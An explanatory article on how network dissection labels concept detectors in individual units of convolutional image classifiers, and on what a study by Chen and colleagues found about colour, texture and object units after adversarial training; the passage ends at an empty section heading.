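# Concept detectors in the individual units of adversarially trained vision networks

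## Units, concepts and adversarial training

A concept detector is a single component of an image-recognition network whose activity matches a visual category people have a name for, such as dog, stripes or sky. Adversarial training trains such a network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. It changes the network's weights, so it can also change what individual components respond to.

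### Units and activation maps

The networks are convolutional neural networks, which classify an image by passing it through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) examines a version of AlexNet (a classifier from 2012) with 64 filters in its first layer. Each filter covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights.

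To apply a filter, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. It usually then passes the result through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network repeats this calculation with the same weights on each patch of the image, producing a grid of numbers called the activation map. Values in the map are high where the image fits the filter's weights.

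A unit is one output channel of a layer, together with its activation map. Many papers call it a neuron or a channel. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, write the map of unit k on image x as A_k(x). First-layer filters read pixels, and filters in later layers read the maps of the layer below. Activity in a lower map raises the unit's activation if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced these weights through the classifier InceptionV1 and described a dog-head unit that draws on units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

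The maps of all the units in a layer form a block of numbers measuring channels by height by width. The numbers at one image position, one per unit, form the activation vector at that position. A layer with 256 units therefore has a 256-dimensional activation space, with each unit as one axis.

### Why researchers name units

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to make its final answers correct, without specifying what its intermediate units should respond to. Yet some units come to respond to recognizable concepts. Bau and colleagues give the examples of a unit for table lamps in a network that classifies places and a unit for bicycle wheels in one that classifies objects.

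If such labels are accurate, they offer a way to break a network's decision into steps a person can follow. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) asked whether a unit that activates on trees matches them by coincidence or helps the network recognize scenes with trees in them. They tested this by forcing units to output zero and measuring which scene classes the network then recognized less accurately. The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on ski resorts were those that detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

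Unit labelling also has a practical motive, which *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) presents as auditing networks before anyone relies on them in medicine or the courts. The *LINE* method uses a language model and an image generator to propose labels. Most work on robust networks has used an older method, network dissection, which labels a unit with the concept whose hand-marked image regions best overlap the regions where the unit is most active.

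Researchers have long disputed whether single units deserve this attention. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly activate a unit, then did the same for random weighted combinations of units. The two sets looked equally coherent to them, and they concluded that meaning belongs to the activation space as a whole and not to its individual axes. A later objection was that units highly selective for one class might even harm performance. In response, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing such a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a particular class, which an average over all classes conceals.

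### Adversarial examples

The same 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r, measured by its length, that would make a classifier assign image x to a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel value within its valid range. The changes they found were hard to see, but they could make AlexNet label a range of photographs "ostrich" that it had previously classified correctly.

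These changes are effective more because of their direction than their size. In the same paper's experiments on handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a calculation on a single linear unit. Let the unit have weights w and input x, and add a perturbation η. Its output becomes

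w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Suppose no entry of η may exceed ε in size. The perturbation that raises the output most adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. If there are n weights with average magnitude m, the output rises by εmn, which grows in proportion to n even though each input value still changes by only ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. Random noise mostly cancels out in the same sum.

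Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the image. The loss is the number that training tries to make small, and the gradient gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. FGSM then takes one step:

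x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here θ denotes the network's weights, y the correct label and L the loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that in practice the attacker also clips the result to keep every pixel value valid.

### Budgets: ε and the two norms

The attacker's budget, ε, is the maximum size of a perturbation, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. The two most common measures in the literature are the L∞ and L2 norms. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the perturbation's entries, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so an L2 budget limits the combined change across all pixels.

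The form of the attack depends on the norm. Under L∞, the best single step changes every pixel value by the full allowance, which is why FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient. Under L2, the best single step is the gradient divided by its L2 norm and multiplied by ε, so the sensitive pixels change most. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this L2 step Fast Gradient L2.

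For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 3 lets an attacker change every value by about 0.008, or two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The same budget would also let the attacker turn three pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. An L∞ attacker with ε = 0.008 could make the first change but not the second.

Values of ε are therefore comparable only between experiments that share a norm, an image size and a pixel scale. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used an L∞ budget of 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8 for small colour photographs. The budget of 8 is on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, so it equals about 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale used for the digits. They also note that when pixel values run from 0 to 1, any L∞ budget above 0.5 allows an attacker to turn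 every image into the same uniform grey.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small, where the worst case ranges over every perturbation within the budget. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the objective is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

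The set S contains all perturbations δ whose norm is at most ε. Adding them to the image x gives a region around x called the ε-ball. An L∞ ball is a high-dimensional cube, and an L2 ball is an ordinary ball in high dimensions. E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is training against that attack.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on approximations. FGSM is the cheapest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual choice: it takes many small steps in place of one large one, and recomputes the gradient after each. For an L∞ budget the update is

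x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) ),

where α is the step size. Π, the projection, moves any point that has left the ε-ball to the nearest point inside it. For L∞ that means clipping each pixel's change to ε, and for L2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε. (Despite the word "descent", the attack climbs the loss.) Mądry and colleagues start it from a random point in the ball.

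In each round of adversarial training, the program takes a batch of images and runs PGD on each against the current weights. It computes the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. For the next batch, it runs PGD against the updated weights. With seven PGD steps, each weight update needs about eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues used seven steps of size 0.5 with an L2 budget of 3 for their ImageNet networks.

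Adversarial training treats the perturbed images as fixed while adjusting the weights, even though the best attack depends on those weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly in a network with ReLUs, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the worst-case loss fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that PGD usually comes near the worst an attacker with gradients can do, though it cannot rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that the search misses.

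How robust a network becomes depends heavily on the attack used in training. In an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on clean images with the loss on FGSM images, which sharply reduced errors on FGSM examples. But Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, a network trained only against FGSM overfits to that narrow set of perturbations and gains no resistance to PGD. When ε is small, the loss is nearly linear within the ε-ball, so training with a one-step attack works almost as well as training with a multi-step one.

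"Robust" is a relative term here. On the small colour photographs, the best PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget as in training. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. Below, a standard network is one trained on ordinary images, and a robust network is the same architecture after adversarial training. The adversarial training objective has no term for units or concepts, so any effect on them is a by-product.

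### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units can't be described by a single concept. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images synthesized to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than some subtle quality that cats and cars share. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic. Polysemantic units make a network hard to read because the ambiguities multiply. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the one weight between them represents 25 possible relations.

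A common explanation for polysemanticity, which is a property of a single unit, is superposition, which is a property of how a whole layer stores its features. Writers often treat the two words as near-synonyms despite this difference.

To see the difference, one has to allow that a feature need not sit on a single unit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a feature as a direction in activation space: the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and represents two features, dog (with strength d) and stripes (with strength s). In the tidiest arrangement A = d and B = s, and both units are monosemantic. Now rotate the two feature directions by 45 degrees:

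A = (d − s)/√2, B = (d + s)/√2.

Unit B's activation now rises for both dogs and stripes, while A's rises for dogs and falls for stripes, so both units are polysemantic. But the feature directions are still at right angles, and no information is lost, since (A + B)/√2 gives back d exactly and (B − A)/√2 gives back s. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same rotation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that the choice of axes affects polysemantic responses but not the angles between features.

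Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. This happens if the same two units must also represent a third feature, such as sky. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some must overlap, and reading one feature then picks up a little of the others (interference). Shi and colleagues use a more exact definition, which requires that the feature directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover each feature's strength to a stated accuracy. The rotated pair above is not an example of superposition under either definition.

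A layer in superposition has more features than units, so at least two features must share a unit, which makes that unit polysemantic, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) observes. Other units in the layer may still be monosemantic. Polysemantic units do not establish superposition, because they can also appear when a layer has enough units for every feature. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small artificial networks with 1,024 units for 512 features. Depending on the learning rate, training produced mostly monosemantic or mostly polysemantic units, at the same loss.

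In convolutional networks, the ReLU encourages features to align with units because it acts on each unit separately. In the rotated example, it would set A to zero whenever stripes outweighed dog, destroying information, unless a bias kept A positive. Elhage and colleagues call the unit axes in such networks a privileged basis, and stress that a privileged basis encourages alignment but doesn't guarantee it.

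A unit that is polysemantic because of rotation looks the same as one that is polysemantic because of superposition. A better choice of axes can completely undo a rotation, but if there are more features than axes, no choice of axes gives every feature its own. So if adversarial training left a network with fewer polysemantic units, its features might have rotated towards the unit axes, or the network might represent fewer features.

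The evidence on robust networks appears to conflict. Chen and colleagues, among others, counted units that match named concepts and reported fewer object detectors after adversarial training. Other researchers examined synthesized images, toy models or learned directions and reported cleaner features. The two approaches may be measuring different things, since a unit can respond to one clean feature that the list of concepts doesn't include.

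## How network dissection labels a unit, and what its counts mean

Most counts of concept detectors in robust networks use network dissection, a method Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. Its steps are simple, but several favour some kinds of concept over others, and the final count is little help in judging whether a unit is polysemantic.

### From labelled images to a detector

The images and labels come from Broden (the "broadly and densely labelled dataset"), which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It has six categories of concept:

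| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Area a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | Whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Marked region |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Marked region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Marked region |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Individual pixels |

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the paper, gives a total of 1,197 concepts. That is less than the sum of the rows, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Software labelled each pixel with one of eleven common colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as cat, leg and black.

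Network dissection runs all the images through the network and records each unit's activation maps. It then sets a separate threshold for each unit, which only 0.5% of that unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. A unit that responds weakly overall therefore has the same share of activations above its threshold as one that responds strongly. In a layer with 14-by-14 activation maps, this share averages about one position per image, though a selective unit will exceed its threshold at many positions in some images and at none in most.

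The maps are much coarser than the labels, so the method enlarges each map to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between the known points. Pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the unit's mask. Below, these are the pixels the unit "lights". The score of unit k for concept c is the intersection over union (IoU) of the unit's masks M_k and the concept's label masks L_c:

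IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

The sums run over images x before the division, so the score is a single ratio for the whole dataset, not an average of per-image scores. They include only images with at least one label in the same category as c. For example, the score for "striped" depends only on images with a texture label. If the unit also activates on window blinds in street scenes without texture labels, those pixels do not lower the score.

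Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest IoU. To summarize a layer, they count its unique detectors, meaning the different concepts among these labels, so thirty units labeled "dog" add one to the count.

In 2020 Bau and colleagues changed some of these settings. They used the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%, and replaced the hand-made labels with the output of a segmentation network (a model that assigns concepts to pixels), which gave them 1,825 concepts. With these settings, the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These totals are not comparable with totals from the 2017 settings.

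### What a score of 0.04 means

Suppose a unit lights 10,000 pixels in the whole dataset. Lamps cover 8,000 pixels, and the unit lights 1,000 of those. The union is 10,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 17,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000/17,000 = 0.059. The unit counts as a lamp detector even though 90% of the pixels it lights are not part of a lamp.

Suppose another unit also lights 10,000 pixels, of which 9,000 are green. Green is common and covers 200,000 pixels, so the union is 201,000 pixels and the IoU is 9,000/201,000 = 0.045. This unit barely passes and scores lower than the lamp unit, although 90% of its lit area is green.

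The IoU combines two fractions that behave differently in these examples. Purity, p, is the share of the unit's lit area that lies on the concept: 10% for the lamp unit and 90% for the green one. Coverage, r, is the share of the concept that the unit lights: 12.5% for lamps and 4.5% for green. Dividing the union by the intersection gives

IoU = 1 / (1/p + 1/r − 1).

A unit therefore passes the 0.04 cut-off whenever 1/p + 1/r is less than 26. If it covers a concept completely, a purity just above 4% is enough.

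A unit is still unlikely to pass by chance. If 10,000 pixels are 0.5% of the dataset, a unit that lit that many at random would hit about 0.5% of the lamp pixels, or about 40, rather than 1,000. So the lamp unit does respond to lamps, or to something that tends to accompany them, though lamps may be a small part of what it responds to.

Fixing the share of pixels that a unit lights also limits its score for any broad concept. A unit that lights 0.5% of the pixels cannot score above 0.005/q for a concept that covers a larger share q. If q exceeds one eighth, this limit is below the 0.04 threshold, so no unit can pass, even a pure detector, whose lit pixels all belong to the concept. Since every pixel has one of eleven colours, the average colour covers about 9% of the dataset, and a pure detector for it would score only 0.055. Lighting 1% of the pixels, as in the 2020 version, doubles the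 limit. Whether a unit counts as a colour detector is therefore unusually sensitive to the chosen share of lit pixels, which is unrelated to the network.

Scores are mostly low. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, dissected the last 512 units of ResNet-18, another scene classifier, and found that each unit's best label had an IoU of 0.059 on average, the same as the lamp unit's. The segmentation network that Bau and colleagues used in 2020, which was trained for the task, averaged 0.234 on objects. A few single units do as well, such as the bus and airplane units that Zhou and colleagues found in two of the deeper networks, which scored above 0.25.

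Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, object to calling such units detectors. They took the units with the highest dissection scores for "bus" in three networks and measured how strongly each responded to photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. On average, buses activated the units more than other things did, but the ranges of activation overlapped heavily. For at least one unit, none of the 60 images that activated it most came from a bus class.

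Bau and colleagues reported a more favourable result for a VGG-16 unit with an IoU of 0.09 for airplanes. A threshold on the unit's peak activation separated airplanes from other ImageNet images with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which weights the two groups equally. The two results are compatible because airplanes are rare. Suppose the unit is right 85.6% of the time on both kinds of image. Airplanes make up two of the 1,000 classes, so among 1,000 typical images the unit would respond to about 1.7 of the 2 airplanes and about 144 of the 998 other images. A response would make an airplane more likely, but nearly all the images that activate the unit would show something else.

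### Rotating the units

Szegedy and colleagues had proposed that any direction in activation space matches concepts as well as a unit does, which would leave little reason to label units in particular. Bau and colleagues tested this idea on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet scene classifier.

Bau and colleagues multiplied the activation vector at every image position by a random 256 by 256 rotation matrix Q, so that each new axis was a weighted mixture of all 256 units. Applying the inverse rotation, Qᵀ, before the next layer restores the original activations exactly, so the network's predictions do not change. But when they dissected the mixtures as though they were units, they found 80% fewer unique detectors. They also tried partial rotations, and the count fell further as the rotation increased.

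Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, a scene classifier and an object classifier. The detector count dropped in both, and more in the scene classifier, which had more detectors to start with. They also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. After they retrained the later layers of a scene classifier, its accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

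The same paper suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between units and random mixtures of units. The images that most activated some mixtures, such as one that matched heads, looked highly consistent, but these mixtures had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single unit. A handful of top images is too small a sample to show this difference.

The experiment shows that rotation alone can cut the number of unique detectors by four fifths. The axes of a trained network are therefore special, which fits the account of the ReLU as encouraging features to align with units. A lower count after adversarial training could also be caused by rotation. The experiment doesn't show that the original units are monosemantic, since a unit with a purity of 10% can count as a detector before the rotation.

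Some ordinary changes to training may have this effect. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspected that batch normalization makes the axes easier to rotate during training, but did not test this. Removing dropout, which randomly turns off units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, so such a shift is not necessarily specific to adversarial training. Large differences in counts are less likely to be due to chance, because AlexNets trained from different random initial weights had similar counts.

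### Four summaries of a layer

The simplest summary is the share of units that pass the threshold. If it falls from 60% to 40%, the units that dropped out may now respond to several unrelated things, to one thing that is missing from the list, or to a listed concept with slightly less overlap than before. The units that still pass may be as impure as the lamp unit. A change in this share is therefore evidence about how well units match the list, but it doesn't show whether polysemanticity rose or fell.

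The number of unique detectors measures the variety of concepts, but it also depends partly on the size of the layer. When Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, the number rose, though widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little. In the comparison of architectures by Zhou and colleagues, ResNet had the most unique detectors, but VGG had the most per unit. The number can also fall when units become more specific. If two units that respond to different breeds of dog replace a dog unit and a horse unit, the layer loses a unique detector, even if neither new unit is polysemantic.

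Counting the concepts that each unit matches comes closer to the definition of polysemanticity, which requires several *unrelated* features. But related labels inflate the count. For example, a unit that responds only to the legs of black cats might match the labels cat, leg and black. The count also misses features outside the concept list, so a unit that responds to cats and to some unlisted pattern might match only cat. Using this measure requires keeping every label above the threshold, where the standard procedure keeps only the best match, and then judging which labels are related.

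Purity bears most directly on the question because it measures how much of a unit's strong response one concept accounts for. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) calls it activation coverage, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls it recall. High purity for a narrow concept such as lamp is good evidence that the unit's strongest activations have a single meaning. It is weaker evidence when the concept is broad, since a unit could have 90% purity for green because it responds to both frogs and billiard tables.

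Low purity is also ambiguous, as an example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows. A unit responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Its purity is 0.67 for "dog", which is too narrow a label, and 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Its IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". If the list of labels lacked "pet", the same unit would appear to be an impure dog detector.

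The example also shows why IoU is a reasonable way to choose a label. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a correct concept's labels, and by adding spurious ones. IoU was one of only five measures whose scores reliably dropped in both cases, and purity alone was not among them. The problem with detector counts is that they also use IoU to judge how much of a unit's behaviour the label describes, which a score for choosing the best available label does not measure.

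### Concepts the list lacks

Bau and colleagues warned that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will score badly, even if the concept is clear to a person. For example, Mu and Andreas found a ResNet-18 unit that appeared to respond to cradles, buses and fire escapes. These all have vertical rails, but Broden has no label for vertical rails.

Mu and Andreas searched for logical formulas of up to ten concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, to get past the limit of one label per unit. Network dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best ten-concept formula covered pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, excluded football fields, and had an IoU of 0.17. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, so its single label was too narrow. Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Some of that gain may be artificial, because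 La Rosa and colleagues point out that making a formula longer can in itself raise the IoU.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand and judged 40 of them (31%) to be polysemantic. Of the other 88, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as a set of words for towers. Another 10 responded to a special case of a listed concept, such as water that is not blue. Like the rails unit, the remaining 28 responded to one visual pattern, but the words in their formulas seemed unrelated. Someone who judged by the words alone would have called these 28 polysemantic too, for a total of 68. The classification depends on two people's judgement, but it is a much more direct measure of polysemanticity than a count of detectors.

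Human raters have also checked the standard labels. Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images for each AlexNet unit, with the strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. They compared only units whose description people had already agreed on. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the dissection labels and 91% of the descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

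In the breakdown by Zhou and colleagues, dissection labels were least reliable for textures. In the last layer, raters accepted 75% of the labels for object units but only 39% of those for texture units. They accepted 96% of the human descriptions of the same texture units. There were only 23 texture units, so the texture percentages are rough. People could see what these units responded to, but Broden's 47 textures often didn't include it. A reported rise in texture detectors is therefore less trustworthy than an equally large change in object detectors.

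Newer methods depend less on a fixed list of concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the hand-made masks with segmentation models that can mark any concept a user names, but the user has to think of a concept, such as vertical rails, before looking for it. Methods such as CLIP-Dissect and MILAN draw their labels from models of images and text.

### Thresholds, image sets and resampling

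Two thresholds affect a unit's label. Bau and colleagues report that moving the IoU cut-off of 0.04 changes how many units pass in every network but doesn't change how the networks rank. This supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't address the activation threshold, which limits the analysis to the top 0.5% of a unit's responses. La Rosa and colleagues found that lowering the activation threshold favours some categories of label and penalizes others. They warn that a layer that looks uninterpretable at its highest activations may be interpretable at lower ones, and the reverse. For example, if a unit responded strongly to dogs and moderately to cars, standard dissection would detect only the response to dogs.

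The choice of images matters at least as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) dissected a ResNet-18 scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two image sets that are both part of Broden. Most ADE20k images are scenes, while Pascal has many more animals. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Of 123 units that passed the threshold with both sets, 60 received very different labels (69 by the count in the paper's appendix). One was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

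This could mean that the units are polysemantic, with each image set revealing a different feature. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this because the units' IoU for the label from the other set was nearly always below 0.04. But a concept that is rare in an image set can only get a low IoU there. If horses cover 0.01% of the pixels in a set and a unit is active on 0.5%, its IoU for horses cannot exceed 0.02, even if it is active on every horse. The test therefore cannot rule out a unit that responds to both pool tables and horses.

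Labels can change even when the images come from the same source. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this with a bootstrap. They drew 100 new image sets at random from the original, each the same size as the original and sampled with replacement, so some images repeat and others are left out. They ran network dissection on each set and recorded how often a unit received its most common label.

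In ResNet-50, a unit's most common label came up in 79.2% of the runs on average, and it took about two labels per unit to account for 90% of the runs. The most common label came up in 91.3% of runs for ViT-B/16, a transformer, but in only 27.8% for ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, where it took about seven labels per unit to account for 90% of runs.

According to the analysis by Yan and colleagues, a label is likely to be unstable when there are few images or when the second-best concept scores almost as well as the best. Instability doesn't prove that a unit is polysemantic, since the top concepts may be near-synonyms such as "sea" and "water". A label can also be stable but poor, because the same badly matching concept can score highest every time. The bootstrap keeps the source of the images fixed, so it misses the larger changes that Ramaswamy and colleagues found between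 sources. In ResNet-50, 79.2% of labels match the unit's usual one, so about one in five differs when only the sample of images changes. This is a useful reference point for a study that compares a unit's labels under two conditions.

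## Dissecting robust and standard ImageNet networks

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) adapted Zhou's network dissection code to compare the units of standard and robust ImageNet classifiers. They found that the robust networks had more units labelled with colours and textures and fewer labelled with objects. The change in labels is clear, but it is less certain that the robust networks lost object detectors, partly because of how the study counted labels and partly because the robust networks are much less accurate.

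### Three pairs of networks

The study covers AlexNet, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues downloaded pretrained standard versions and trained the robust versions themselves, using only images that PGD had perturbed with an L2 budget of 3. They dissected every unit in five layers of AlexNet, twelve of GoogLeNet and five of ResNet-50. Later layers are usually wider, so they contribute more units to the totals. In ResNet-50, the last of the five layers has 2,048 of the 3,904 dissected units.

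In the table, arrows run from the standard network to the robust one, and the attack has the same settings as in training.

| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units dissected | 1,152 | 5,808 | 3,904 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 56.5% → 39.8% | 69.8% → 43.6% | 76.1% → 57.9% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.2% → 22.3% | 0.1% → 31.2% | 0.4% → 36.1% |
| Colour units | +117% | +102% | more |
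| Texture units | +7% | +34% | more |
| Object units | −28% | −20% | fewer |
| Part units | fewer | −26% | fewer |
| Net share of units moving to colour or texture | 11% | 15% | 10% |

The colour percentages look large partly because colour units are rare. The standard ResNet-50 has 127 of them, about 3% of the units dissected, so doubling that number would add only another 3%. The last row shows the scale better, with roughly 130 units in AlexNet, 870 in GoogLeNet and 390 in ResNet-50.

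Chen and colleagues describe these as neurons that shift their roles, but the figures compare two populations of units, and they did not follow any individual unit from one role to another. The two networks in each pair come from separate training runs, so the 19th unit of a layer in one has no particular relation to the 19th unit of the same layer in the other.

Although there is only one network of each kind, chance is unlikely to explain changes this large, because Bau and colleagues found similar counts in AlexNets that started from different random weights. Unstable labels are also unlikely to explain the changes. Resampling the test images changes about one label in five in ResNet-50, but there is no obvious reason for this to shift labels from objects to colours in all three architectures.

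The increases in colour and texture units are often larger in later layers. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because later units are more specialized for the task. Early layers also have few object units to lose. When Zhou and colleagues had human raters check AlexNet units, 2 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer were object units, compared with 114 of 194 in the last.

### From dogs to skies

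Compared with standard AlexNet, robust AlexNet has 30 fewer dog units, 13 fewer cat units and 11 fewer person units, but 40 more sky units and 12 more ceiling units. It also has many more texture units for simple patterns such as "striped" and "banded".

Broden classes sky and ceiling as objects, so the 28% fall in object units is the net result of gains for sky and ceiling and larger losses among animals, people and other things. Chen and colleagues describe the change as a move from complex to simpler objects. But a unit could be labelled "sky" or "ceiling" because it responds to any large, smooth, pale area, in which case the label would describe it poorly.

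The networks' weights give some support to this reading. Chen and colleagues measured the roughness of each filter by its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights. The average fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. It rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20, although the first-layer filters there did become smoother.

Smooth filters average out differences between neighbouring pixels. When Chen and colleagues added mild random noise to the images, the first-layer activation maps of standard AlexNet became rougher, while those of robust AlexNet hardly changed. A network that discards fine detail this early has less information for recognizing fur or faces in later layers, but can still recognize a sky. This loss of detail might explain the new labels, though nobody has shown that the smooth filters cause them.

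The explanation doesn't account for colour as well. Many first-layer edge filters are colourful in standard AlexNet but black and white in the robust version. The additional colour units appear mainly in the fourth and fifth layers, so they are not simply copies of more colourful early filters.

The loss of 30 dog units also does not show how well robust AlexNet represents dogs. The network may have kept other dog units, in which case "dog" would still count as a unique detector. It may also represent dogs by a combination of several units. Chen and colleagues dissected only single units, so they could not distinguish such a combination from the loss of the dog feature.

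### A label for every unit

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector only if its best IoU exceeded 0.04. Chen and colleagues write that they labeled each unit with its highest-IoU concept, and they mention no minimum IoU. In their appendix, they list the layers and say they used activations after the ReLU, but they give no minimum there either.

If every unit received a label, the standard and robust versions of a network have the same total number of labels (1,152 for AlexNet), so any decrease in one category must be matched by an increase in others. The results would then show how the best available labels shifted, but not whether the number of detectors in Bau and colleagues' sense rose or fell.

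Suppose a unit in the standard network has an IoU of 0.05 for "dog" and 0.03 for "brown", and a similar unit in the robust network has 0.025 for "dog" and 0.03 for "brown". The study would label the first an object unit and the second a colour unit, although both match brown equally well. The original method, with its cut-off of 0.04, would label the first a dog detector and leave the second unlabelled. The study would therefore report one more colour detector in the robust network than in the standard one, while the original method would report one fewer detector overall.

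The rise in colour labels still probably means that the robust networks have more units without a strong object match, whatever those units respond to instead. Even a pure detector for an average colour cannot score much above 0.055, so a unit whose best label is a common colour has no strong match with any object on the list.

It is unclear how many of the labels would pass the usual cut-off of 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of network dissection, points out that only a small fraction of units exceeded it even in the ResNet that Bau and colleagues found most interpretable. Chen and colleagues give scores for three units: two in standard AlexNet, which score 0.057 for "spiralled" and 0.054 for "cobwebbed", and one in robust AlexNet, which scores 0.041 for "banded". All three pass, but they were chosen as illustrations and so are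 a poor guide to the typical unit.

The distribution of best scores in each network would show whether the robust networks have fewer detectors than the standard ones, or as many but for different concepts. The best scores of robust units would generally be lower in the first case and about the same in the second.

### Purer units or simpler ones

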